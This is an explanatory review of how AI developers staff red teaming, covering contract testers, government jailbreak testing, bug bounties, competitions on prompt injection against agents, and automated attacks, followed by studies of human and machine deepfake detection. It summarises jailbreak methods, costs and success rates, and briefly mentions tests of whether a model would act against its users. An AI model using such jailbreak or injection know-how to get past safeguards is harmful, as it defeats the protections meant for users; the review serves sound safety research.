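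OpenAI prefers firms that have tested its earlier models, because they know its policies and can build on old attacks. But testers who know a system well may keep looking for the faults they expect, as one of the Chinese red teamers warned. A firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra too, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. That result is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or how long they spent.

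Some contract testers work for a company other than the model's developer. In the job notice *AI Red Teamer*, Trajectory Labs sought a contractor to test models such as GPT-5 and Claude for an unnamed security start-up, for at least 30 hours a week. The contractor reports to the start-up and may have no contact with the companies whose models they attack, and no say in what those companies fix.

### A government red team

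The UK AI Security Institute lists a red team among its units on its job board. In February 2026 the team published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Its publications, listed by the institute, also include tests of whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against its users' intentions, and a study with Anthropic of how attackers could corrupt a model's training data.

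The institute's staff get their income from the government rather than from developers, but they rely on developers for early access. OpenAI gave the institute even more information about GPT-5.6 than it gave the private firms, including the exact wording of its policies.

The institute can't make a developer wait for a fix, judging by OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. With GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, though the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

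These cases show that an outside tester can be well informed and financially independent and still have no say over the release date. Only the developer or a law can give a tester that power. The cases don't prove that OpenAI was reckless. The company also monitors accounts and bans people who misuse its models, and no developer can promise that a model has no jailbreaks left.

### Bounties as a substitute for staff

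A bug bounty lets a developer pay for results instead of time. OpenAI contracted its 19 biologists for a campaign in which 43 of the 46 reports had little practical value to an attacker. With a bounty that rewarded only the other three, it would have paid nothing for the rest. The risk of unpaid work may put off specialists who can earn a reliable fee elsewhere.

OpenAI uses bounties mainly to catch what earlier testing missed. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release, and it relies partly on its bug bounty to learn of such discoveries. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* links to a biology bounty for that model, announced on April 23, 2026. Offering the bounty at or after release avoids showing an unfinished model to people the developer barely knows, but users may be exposed to a flaw before anyone reports it.

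In a bug bounty, the company chooses the target by deciding which flaws earn money, while the hunters choose how to attack and whether to take part. If nobody reports anything, the model may be robust, or the prize may be too small to attract good people. A developer that needs to be sure someone has tested a particular risk has to assign someone to test it.

A bounty also creates work for permanent staff, such as the biosafety specialist who runs OpenAI's. It can reduce the hours employees spend searching for flaws, but it adds hours of checking reports. Hunters cannot insist on a fix, because the company makes the final judgement.

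### Why developers combine them

The need for secrecy is a reason to use permanent staff. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal testers when legal problems or trade secrets make it impractical to bring in outsiders. A tester who learns of a new jailbreak could also leak it, and one who runs a business or a research group gets a head start on rivals by seeing the model early. Developers can reduce these risks by giving early access only to a few people they trust, but they then lose the variety of a larger group.

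Some red teaming, however, needs rare expertise. Anthropic used crowd workers in its earlier research, but its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) covers national security risks, which most crowd workers have no training to judge. As models' answers become more expert, testers need to know more to recognise a dangerous one. Even specialists disagreed when they red teamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its knowledge of biological weapons, and Anthropic described their conclusions as "mixed". A company that had hired only one of them could have been much more confident than the evidence justified.

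Outsiders can also make the results more believable, though some are more independent than others. Microsoft's red team doesn't work for OpenAI, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products that use its models, so it has a stronger reason to find dangerous faults than to publicise them.

Developers also need many more testers just before a release than at other times. To do the biologists' 380 hours of work in ten days with its own staff, OpenAI would have needed about six full-time biologists, assuming eight working days of eight hours each. Most of them might then have had little to do until the next model was ready.

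Automation can cover some of the surge. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. (A GPU-hour here is an hour's work by one Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent.) The institute's experts still found new universal jailbreaks within hours, perhaps partly because they had seen the policies and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra, but that covers only part of the automated testing and excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI did less testing.

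### The published numbers

The table puts together the published figures for staff, testers and hours. Rows marked "history" are from before 2025. Gray Swan's advertisement is undated.

| Date | Who tested or advised | Published figure | What it counts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (history) | Outside experts on GPT-4 | More than 50 people | Participants | OpenAI |
| 2024 (history) | Outside red teamers on GPT-4o | More than 100 people | Participants | OpenAI |
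| December 2024 (history) | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | 11 people | Staff | Schechner |
| August 2025 | All outside testers on GPT-5 | Over 400 people, over 5,000 hours | Participants and their hours | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Testers of violent attack planning | 25 people | Participants | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Contracted biologists | 19 people, about 380 hours | Participants and their hours | OpenAI |
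| August 2025 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Hours only | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Microsoft's experts on GPT-5 | More than 70 people | Staff who took part, not team size | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Mental health experts | More than 170 people | Advisers, not red teamers | OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) |
| April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Time to develop one jailbreak | OpenAI |
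| June 2026 | Private firms on GPT-5.6 | 4 organisations | Organisations, not people | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Private firms on GPT-6 Astra | 4 organisations | Organisations, not people | OpenAI |
| Undated | Gray Swan | About 50 people | All staff, not only red teamers | Gray Swan |

Only the Anthropic figure is the size of a red team, and it comes from a newspaper. Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because the 25 testers and 19 biologists were presumably among the 400. Some people may also have tested several models.

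OpenAI's reported number of outside testers rose from 50 for GPT-4 to 400 for GPT-5, but it may have counted differently each time. The later system cards describe outside campaigns without giving a total number of testers, so it isn't clear whether the number kept rising in 2026. OpenAI could have switched to fewer, more experienced testers, or used more people than ever without publishing the number.

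Companies choose which figures to publish. A large number of testers makes a model look well tested, but few companies have an obvious reason to publish the size of a small permanent team, and competitors could use a headcount to learn where a company is investing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* accepts that companies may do effective red teaming behind closed doors, but warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The public figures don't show which description fits a particular company. OpenAI appears so often in the table because it publishes more than most companies, which doesn't mean it employs the most red teamers.

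## Experiments on what human red teamers find

Software can now generate thousands of attacks on an AI model, so a developer deciding how many red teamers to employ needs to know what each person adds. That depends on what the developer counts, because a program can produce more successful attacks than a person and still miss a whole type of failure, or leave one dangerous reply hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones.

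### People and programs on the same challenges

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI models. A typical challenge gives a language model a secret to protect, and a user solves it by getting the secret out. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program that sends them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

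Mulla and colleagues treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users who automated at least part of the work solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who did everything by hand. The researchers recommend combining human creativity with automation, but in their data, users who combined manual work with automation solved the challenge in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who used automation alone, possibly because some people turned to a program only after failing by hand.

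The gap in success rates between manual and automated attempts is hard to interpret because users chose their own approach, and only about 5% of cases involved any automation. People who write a program are probably more skilled and more determined than the average user. The researchers' labels also depended partly on effort. Their starting rule counted sessions of 10 or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five tries was counted as a manual failure. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a challenge. On the other hand, Mulla and colleagues think users automated more on hard challenges, which would lower the success rate for automation.

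In successful attempts, the median solving time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper describes manual solving as 5.2 times faster, though the ratio of its medians is nearly eight. Few people would write a program for a challenge they can solve in 90 seconds, so the quick challenges were mostly solved by hand.

Manual work had the higher success rate on 5 of the 30 challenges. No more than about 20 people had automated any one of those five, and on one of them the rates were 51% and 50%. The paper is also inconsistent about where people do better. It attributes an advantage in systematic searching to automation, but reports that people working by hand solved systematic challenges 13 minutes faster. The clearest single result favours automation. About half of the 33 users on one challenge wrote programs, and nine of them solved it, while nobody solved it by hand.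 Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, also makes red teaming software, so it benefits when automation looks good.

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared attacks put together by experts with random ones (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers started with 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They used software to test four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

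| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attempt, the experts did about 12 times better than chance on Grok and 26 times better on Gemini. Their jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several areas at once. But each model was weak in nearly the same areas against the experts as against random combinations, so the experts didn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

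Random search was also cheap, at about $58 for one universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. A developer that only wants to know whether its safeguards have a serious hole needs just one such jailbreak, so an expert adds little for that purpose when the model is weak.

Neither method found anything on the two stronger models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Yet experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking before its launch. They could invent attacks and adjust them after each reply, whereas FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. AISI also had inside information, and OpenAI worked before launch to block the attacks AISI found. The two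 results suggest experts add most when a model already resists known techniques, though no experiment has isolated that effect by giving both groups the same access to the same version.

Random selection is also a weak baseline. In 2026, it would be fairer to compare a human expert with an AI model that chose the combinations and learned from its failures.

### What large competitions find

Two large competitions in Gray Swan's Arena set people against AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the bigger one, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the other in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

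| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the later competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that entrants were running out of attacks that worked. The total number of successes depends heavily on how long people keep trying, so a developer can't use it as a count of separate flaws.

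Successful attacks also differ in value, and a developer can learn more from one against a well-defended model than from dozens against a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

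A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of the five groups a single person had written every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Without those four people, the other 460 might have produced thousands of successes and still missed some of the most reusable attacks. This suggests that, for an employer, finding the right few testers may matter more than hiring many.

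*AutoRedClaw* (2026) puts the cost of using software to generate a successful attack on an AI agent at no more than 10 cents, a small fraction of the prize money per success in either competition. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, the 10 cents excludes the labour of building the software and checking its results, and the prize money doesn't account for the hours of entrants who won nothing.

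Developers still pay for competitions. Gray Swan repeated the later one five times between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty with large prizes for attacks on AI agents set up the way customers use them.

It is becoming harder to know how much of a competition result is human work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that organisers of hacking contests can hardly enforce limits on AI in online rounds, because they are unlikely to catch anyone. One online contest that did try to enforce limits banned around a hundred teams after it closed. Entrants in AI red teaming competitions are also tempted to use AI, so recent results may measure people working with AI.

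### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

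Both systems had a universal jailbreak, but an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one in the later system. An hour was enough for the earlier system but not for the later one, so a manager who planned the later test around the earlier result would have allowed far too little time.

The time experts need also depends on the risk being tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's experts needed five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A team testing many lightly defended risks could therefore need fewer expert hours than a team testing only biological misuse. The paper also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

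The time experts need to jailbreak a model doesn't seem to have kept rising at the same pace in 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and quickly jailbroke GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were for hacking rather than biology, so these cases don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. AISI's automated attack method may also have taken over some of the experts' work since February.

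AISI's testers have help that most attackers lack. OpenAI has given them its policies, its monitor's reasoning, prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. It has also switched off individual protections so that they could test the others separately. An outside firm without this access would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

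The published hours also cover only finding a working jailbreak, not reporting it or testing the developer's fix, so they are a minimum for estimating staff needs. Even thousands of hours of testing can't guarantee that every jailbreak is found. OpenAI's testers spent about 5,000 hours on GPT-5, yet SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it.

### The work left over when AI agents run the tests

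*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), another paper from Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, in about three hours. A person described the objectives in ordinary language, the agent chose, ran and scored the attacks, and the person reviewed the results. Dreadnode says this cuts weeks of work to hours. But one run against one model can't show what a human team would have found, and somebody still has to decide which results are real.

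Checking the findings of an automated run can be a large job. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a three-minute run reported 26 findings, of which only 5 were real attacks, all of the same type. Three one-minute runs together reported 7 findings, of which 3 were real attacks, but these covered two types. The short runs left a reviewer 4 false alarms to dismiss instead of 21.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported a success rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were. Readers of most of these papers can't tell whether a method found many different weaknesses or the same one repeatedly.

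Success rates depend on who or what scores the replies. Wan and colleagues gave 1,040 replies from two models to eight automatic evaluators drawn from the papers, and one of the researchers also labelled every reply. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. The human labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One evaluator rated Llama-2 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, and another found the reverse.

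The evaluators had particular trouble with misinformation. One has no category for it and failed to flag many replies to requests for things like fake news. It also flagged dozens of replies that the researcher considered harmless, mostly refusals to help with bombs or weapons.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher counted as successful attacks. So a company could run several evaluators and ask people to read mainly the disputed replies, about 11% of the total here. The models and some of the evaluators are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may disagree less. One person assigned all the human labels, and another reader might have labeled some replies differently.

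Someone also has to decide what the software should look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, then tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They gave the same attacking software 45 versions of the instructions. With each version, the software generated 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in total.

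Instructions that named either a broad harm or a very specific one led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. The 45 versions of the instructions came from only five original sets, each with a different mix of length, examples and definitions, so the effect of any one feature is uncertain.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still shape automated red teaming, because a person writes the instructions. Their experiment supports the idea that instructions matter, but it doesn't show that a person has to write them. A language model rewrote the instructions for each harm in the experiment, and another model could perhaps choose the harms. A company would still have to decide which harms it is willing to risk, which is partly a question of values.

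*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that software should support human judgement because the field has no standard measure of success. The lack of one is also a problem for human teams, because their managers can't easily show that the teams are better than the software.

### Whether the tester's background matters

A good way to test whether experts find more serious failures than a crowd is to give both groups the same model and the same amount of time, and have judges rate how dangerous each finding is without knowing who made it. Neither of Gray Swan's competitions did this. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 come closer, because biologists and competition entrants both looked for ways to get help with bioweapons. But OpenAI didn't grade the two groups' reports by the same standard, so the results don't show which group found more serious failures.

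The early mass exercises, such as Anthropic's crowd study and the 2023 contest at DEF CON, are now dated. An ordinary person could recognise many of the failures they looked for, such as a mistake in maths, but it may take a specialist to notice a dangerous answer from one of today's models.

Even a careful reader with written rules can misjudge replies on unfamiliar topics. The researcher who labelled replies for Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as true. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's harm ratings could change by 100 points when a dangerous prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. It suggests having experts review the ratings to identify topics that other raters don't know enough to judge. A company could therefore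 use a crowd to search for failures and specialists to grade them, which would need fewer specialists than having them do both.

Red teamers' personal background is relevant as well as their subject expertise. Ren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's own experiences help them notice harms that others overlook. Organisers of public exercises have recruited with this in mind. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American exercise in late 2024 that enrolled 457 people to test three language models, and a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

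The case for varied testers is strongest when the harm depends on language. A team that doesn't read a language can't reliably tell whether a joke in it is a slur. For other harms, the benefit is plausible but hard to measure, because a varied group may also be a larger one. An experiment would have to compare a varied group with an equally large group of similar people, then count the harms that one group found and the other missed.

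### Why a contest differs from a product test

The Crucible website can check automatically whether a user has extracted the secret, but a team testing an unreleased product often has no such check. If a chatbot gives a patient vague medical advice, the testers have to decide whether that is a failure, how serious it is and whether it should delay the release. Automation may have a smaller advantage than it does on Crucible when success is this hard to define.

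Entrants in the later Gray Swan competition had an easier task than most real attackers because they could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But each attack was limited to one turn, so the competition didn't measure what an attacker could do over a long conversation. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the competition's success rates as the rates at which attacks would succeed in real use.

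Contestants can also abandon a target that is too hard. Across about 12,000 attempts, they broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. A developer's own team would have to report on the other 24 as well and say how thoroughly it had searched them.

One success is enough to earn points in a contest, but a product team also has to repeat an attack to find out how often it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, each on the model it had originally beaten, some failed.

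## Experiments on how well people spot deepfakes

Employers who hire deepfake detection analysts assume that the analysts can tell real media from fake better than their existing staff can. Dozens of experiments have tested ordinary people, whose scores an analyst should beat, but few have tested professionals.

### Untrained people

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers to estimate how well people detected high-quality deepfakes. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, puts overall accuracy at 55.5% across 86,155 participants. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for pictures and 52% for text. The margin of error for each of these figures included 50%, so people may have been guessing. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so the figures don't cover later generators.

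Newer experiments show a clearer difference between media. On still images of faces, people remain close to chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identifies nine earlier studies of realistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guessing. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a University of Florida experiment in which about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and scored about 50%.

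Deepfakes are easier to spot in video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged 76% of videos correctly. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people scored 75.3% on a mix of real clips and clips that AI had partly altered. A researcher on the Florida study thinks video gives people more information to judge by (University of Florida, 2026). Participants with stronger analytical thinking and internet skills did better on the videos, and those in a good mood did worse, perhaps because they were more trusting.

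Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* made more mistakes on deepfakes than on real videos but were equally confident in their answers on both. An employee's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which files an analyst should check.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people on real recordings and 138 kinds of fake speech. The median score was about 67%, and 72% among people who rated themselves IT experts. Fake voices from commercial services were among the hardest to detect. Listeners did worse on real recordings than on most kinds of fake, which suggests that many now suspect any voice they hear.

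### Skill and suspicion

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an analyst can tell fakes from genuine items or just tends to call things fake. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that a person or detector calls fake, and specificity is the share of genuine items they call genuine, or 100% minus the false positive rate. The table gives invented results for three analysts who each judge 100 fake clips and 100 genuine ones.

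| Invented analyst | Fakes called fake (sensitivity) | Genuine clips called fake | Specificity | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 90% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 40 | 60% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Skilled | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% | 2.1 |

The cautious and suspicious analysts are equally accurate, but the suspicious one misses fewer fakes and raises more false alarms because they need less evidence before answering "fake". Psychologists call this tendency bias. A bank might prefer the suspicious analyst, since a false alarm there usually causes only a short delay, while a newsroom might prefer the cautious one.

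The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), which measures skill separately from any bias towards answering "fake" or "genuine". Psychologists calculate it by converting the rates of answering "fake" for fakes and for genuine items into positions on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtracting the second position from the first. A d′ of zero means that someone can't tell the two apart. A negative d′ means that they answer "fake" more often for genuine items than for fakes.

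*DF26* (2026) shows why both rates matter. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged videos from a new collection and two related ones. They recognised about three-quarters of the real videos in each collection, but they caught only 52.6% of the fakes in the new one, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the others. The students did clearly better than chance on the new collection, although the paper describes 52.6% as barely above it. They called only 24% of the real videos fake, so guessing at that rate would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. Their average scores imply a d′ of roughly 0.8 on the new videos and 1.35 on the collection with the easiest fakes, so the new fakes were much harder to detect.

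### What short training sessions achieve

Simple advice seems to do little to help people spot deepfakes. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed each participant 20 faces and tested several simple kinds of help. Accuracy was just above chance, and none of the help raised it significantly.

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute training session. They pointed out flaws in particular AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. Some participants were super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of recognising faces. Trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes, while untrained super-recognisers caught 41%. Among ordinary participants, the figures were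 51% and 31%.

Training brought the ordinary participants only up to the level of guessing. Their d′ was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, and the published averages imply that the trained group also called about half of the real faces fake. Super-recognisers showed a real gain in skill, with a d′ of 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports that Meike Ramon, who reviewed the study, objected that nobody retested the participants later and that the trained and untrained groups were different people.

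Two newer courses teach people to use their overall impression of a face. AI faces often look well-proportioned and familiar, which untrained people tend to take as signs that a face is real. One of the courses, DISCERN-AI, warns people about this and gives them practice. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, who did worse than chance without the course and better than chance after it. A shortened version still helped 20 days later. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) adds that people caught more fakes and raised fewer false alarms. Computer models trained on the same cues reached 94%.

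In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained people to judge six qualities of a face, including its symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable it is. A Canadian team repeated the experiment successfully. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of training, while Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* says it almost doubled. Both could be right if the university means percentage points and people initially judged about a third of the faces correctly.

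The main uncertainty is whether these gains carry over to other generators. DISCERN-AI used faces from StyleGAN2, Dawel's team also used StyleGAN faces, and Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, which came out in 2021. A lesson about crooked teeth stops helping when a new generator draws teeth correctly. Overall impressions may stay useful longer, because generators learn from millions of faces and tend to produce typical ones. But a fraudster using a newer image generator can ask for an odd-looking, asymmetrical face. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quotes Dawel as saying that her team still has to test other AI faces and make sure the benefits last.

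One training experiment used professionals and more varied pictures. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk by an expert, then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between them couldn't explain the result. Accuracy was 72% before the talk and rose by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts the gain between about 3 and 15 points.

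Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Kamali and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which training improved detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced accuracy on real ones by 5 points. The talk warned analysts against relying too much on any single clue, which may have prevented a similar increase in suspicion of real photographs. The analysts were not retested later, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasted.

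| Experiment | Participants | Without training | With training | Did it last? | Fakes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, super-recognisers | 63 untrained, 76 trained | 41% of fakes caught | 64% of fakes caught | Not tested | StyleGAN3 faces |
| Gray, ordinary people | 61 untrained, 70 trained | 31% of fakes caught | 51% of fakes caught | Not tested | StyleGAN3 faces |
| DISCERN-AI | 661 in four experiments | Below chance | Above chance | Yes, at 20 days | StyleGAN2 faces |
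| Kamali | 32 intelligence analysts | 72% accuracy | About 81% accuracy | Not tested | Varied images from several generators |

### Whether professionals do better

Super-recognisers, whom police forces already use to identify suspects, are only slightly better than ordinary people at detecting fake faces. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes a study in which untrained super-recognisers scored 57%, about 7% better than motivated ordinary people. Some ordinary participants beat some super-recognisers, according to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*.

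The advantage may disappear on video. Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) tested super-recognisers and Berlin police officers on deepfake videos from an older public collection. In one test, 193 people chose the fake from each pair of videos, and in another, 132 people judged videos one at a time. Super-recognisers did not do significantly better than other people in either test, and officers' scores on a police face-recognition test didn't predict how well they detected deepfakes. The paper's regression results imply that the officers chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. This doesn't show that police work made them better at the task, since they had volunteered and their job is not to examine media.

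The two studies also had opposite results on response time. In the Berlin pairs test, slower answers were more often wrong, but among Gray and colleagues' trained ordinary participants, slower people did better. People probably spend longer on difficult items, so slow answers could be wrong more often even if the extra time helps. To find out whether it helps, an experiment would have to assign people different amounts of time.

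*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports the best score by a professional. An investigator with law-enforcement experience judged 150 images, 90 of them fake, with no aid except zooming in. The investigator was right on 94%, missing about five fakes and wrongly flagging about four real images. The best of three free detectors scored 79%.

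However, the study used only two investigators, and no untrained person judged the same images. Many of the fakes came from older generators, so an ordinary person might also have scored well. The investigator often noticed mismatched eyes, badly drawn teeth or weapons with missing parts, but newer generators make fewer such mistakes.

Researchers have hardly tested whether professionals are better than other people at spotting deepfakes. Kamali and colleagues note that few training studies have used professionals, and their own study did not compare them with ordinary people. The role-play with American journalists looked at how they used a detector rather than how accurate they were. Employers who hire analysts for their ability to spot fakes are mostly assuming that analysts are better at it than other people.

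### Detectors outside the laboratory

In the Florida experiment, one algorithm judged 97% of the still faces correctly, far better than the human participants. Detectors do much worse on files found online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that somebody had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

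Open-source detectors' average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the laboratory sets their developers had used to test them. One video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The best commercial detectors did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers had sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

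Outdated training data caused part of the problem. After further training on some of the new files, the same video detector reached 75% accuracy, close to the best commercial one. Its developers would need someone to keep finding and labelling new fakes, which an analyst could do. Even after further training, audio detectors were still about 18 points less accurate when music was playing, and a fraudster can easily add music.

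These tests are two years old, but later ones found similar problems. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews several of them. On one set of pictures that had deceived people, the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance. In another test, simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. Audits of commercial tools found that they performed worse on real political deepfakes than in the laboratory.

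Chandra and colleagues conclude that detectors have not reached the accuracy of human forensic analysts, which they put at 90% or more. They inferred that figure by having members of their own team label a sample of files twice and finding that the labels disagreed on fewer than 10%. They did not test analysts against known answers, and two people can agree and both be wrong, especially if they follow the same written rules. Four of the seven labellers were interns, so the figure doesn't measure experienced examiners' accuracy either.

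### People and detectors together

*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises a 2021 study by Groh and colleagues on combining people with detectors. People who knew they were looking for deepfakes judged 66% of videos correctly, compared with 65% for the leading detector. When 9,492 participants could see the detector's estimate and change their answers, accuracy rose to 73%.

Ramon and colleagues note that when the detector was wrong, people often changed their answers for the worse. The seven-point gain is net of those mistakes. The videos and the detector are old, so 73% is not a good estimate for 2026, but a wrong score can still mislead people.

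Whether a person should defer to a detector depends on which is better at that kind of file. On the Florida faces, an ordinary person would have done better by always following the better algorithm, but Rettinger and colleagues' investigator would have done worse by always following a detector. When the investigator and one of the three detectors disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time. When they agreed, they were right 97% of the time. The investigator and the best detector agreed on 77% of images, so an employer could accept those answers and spend more time on the other 23%.

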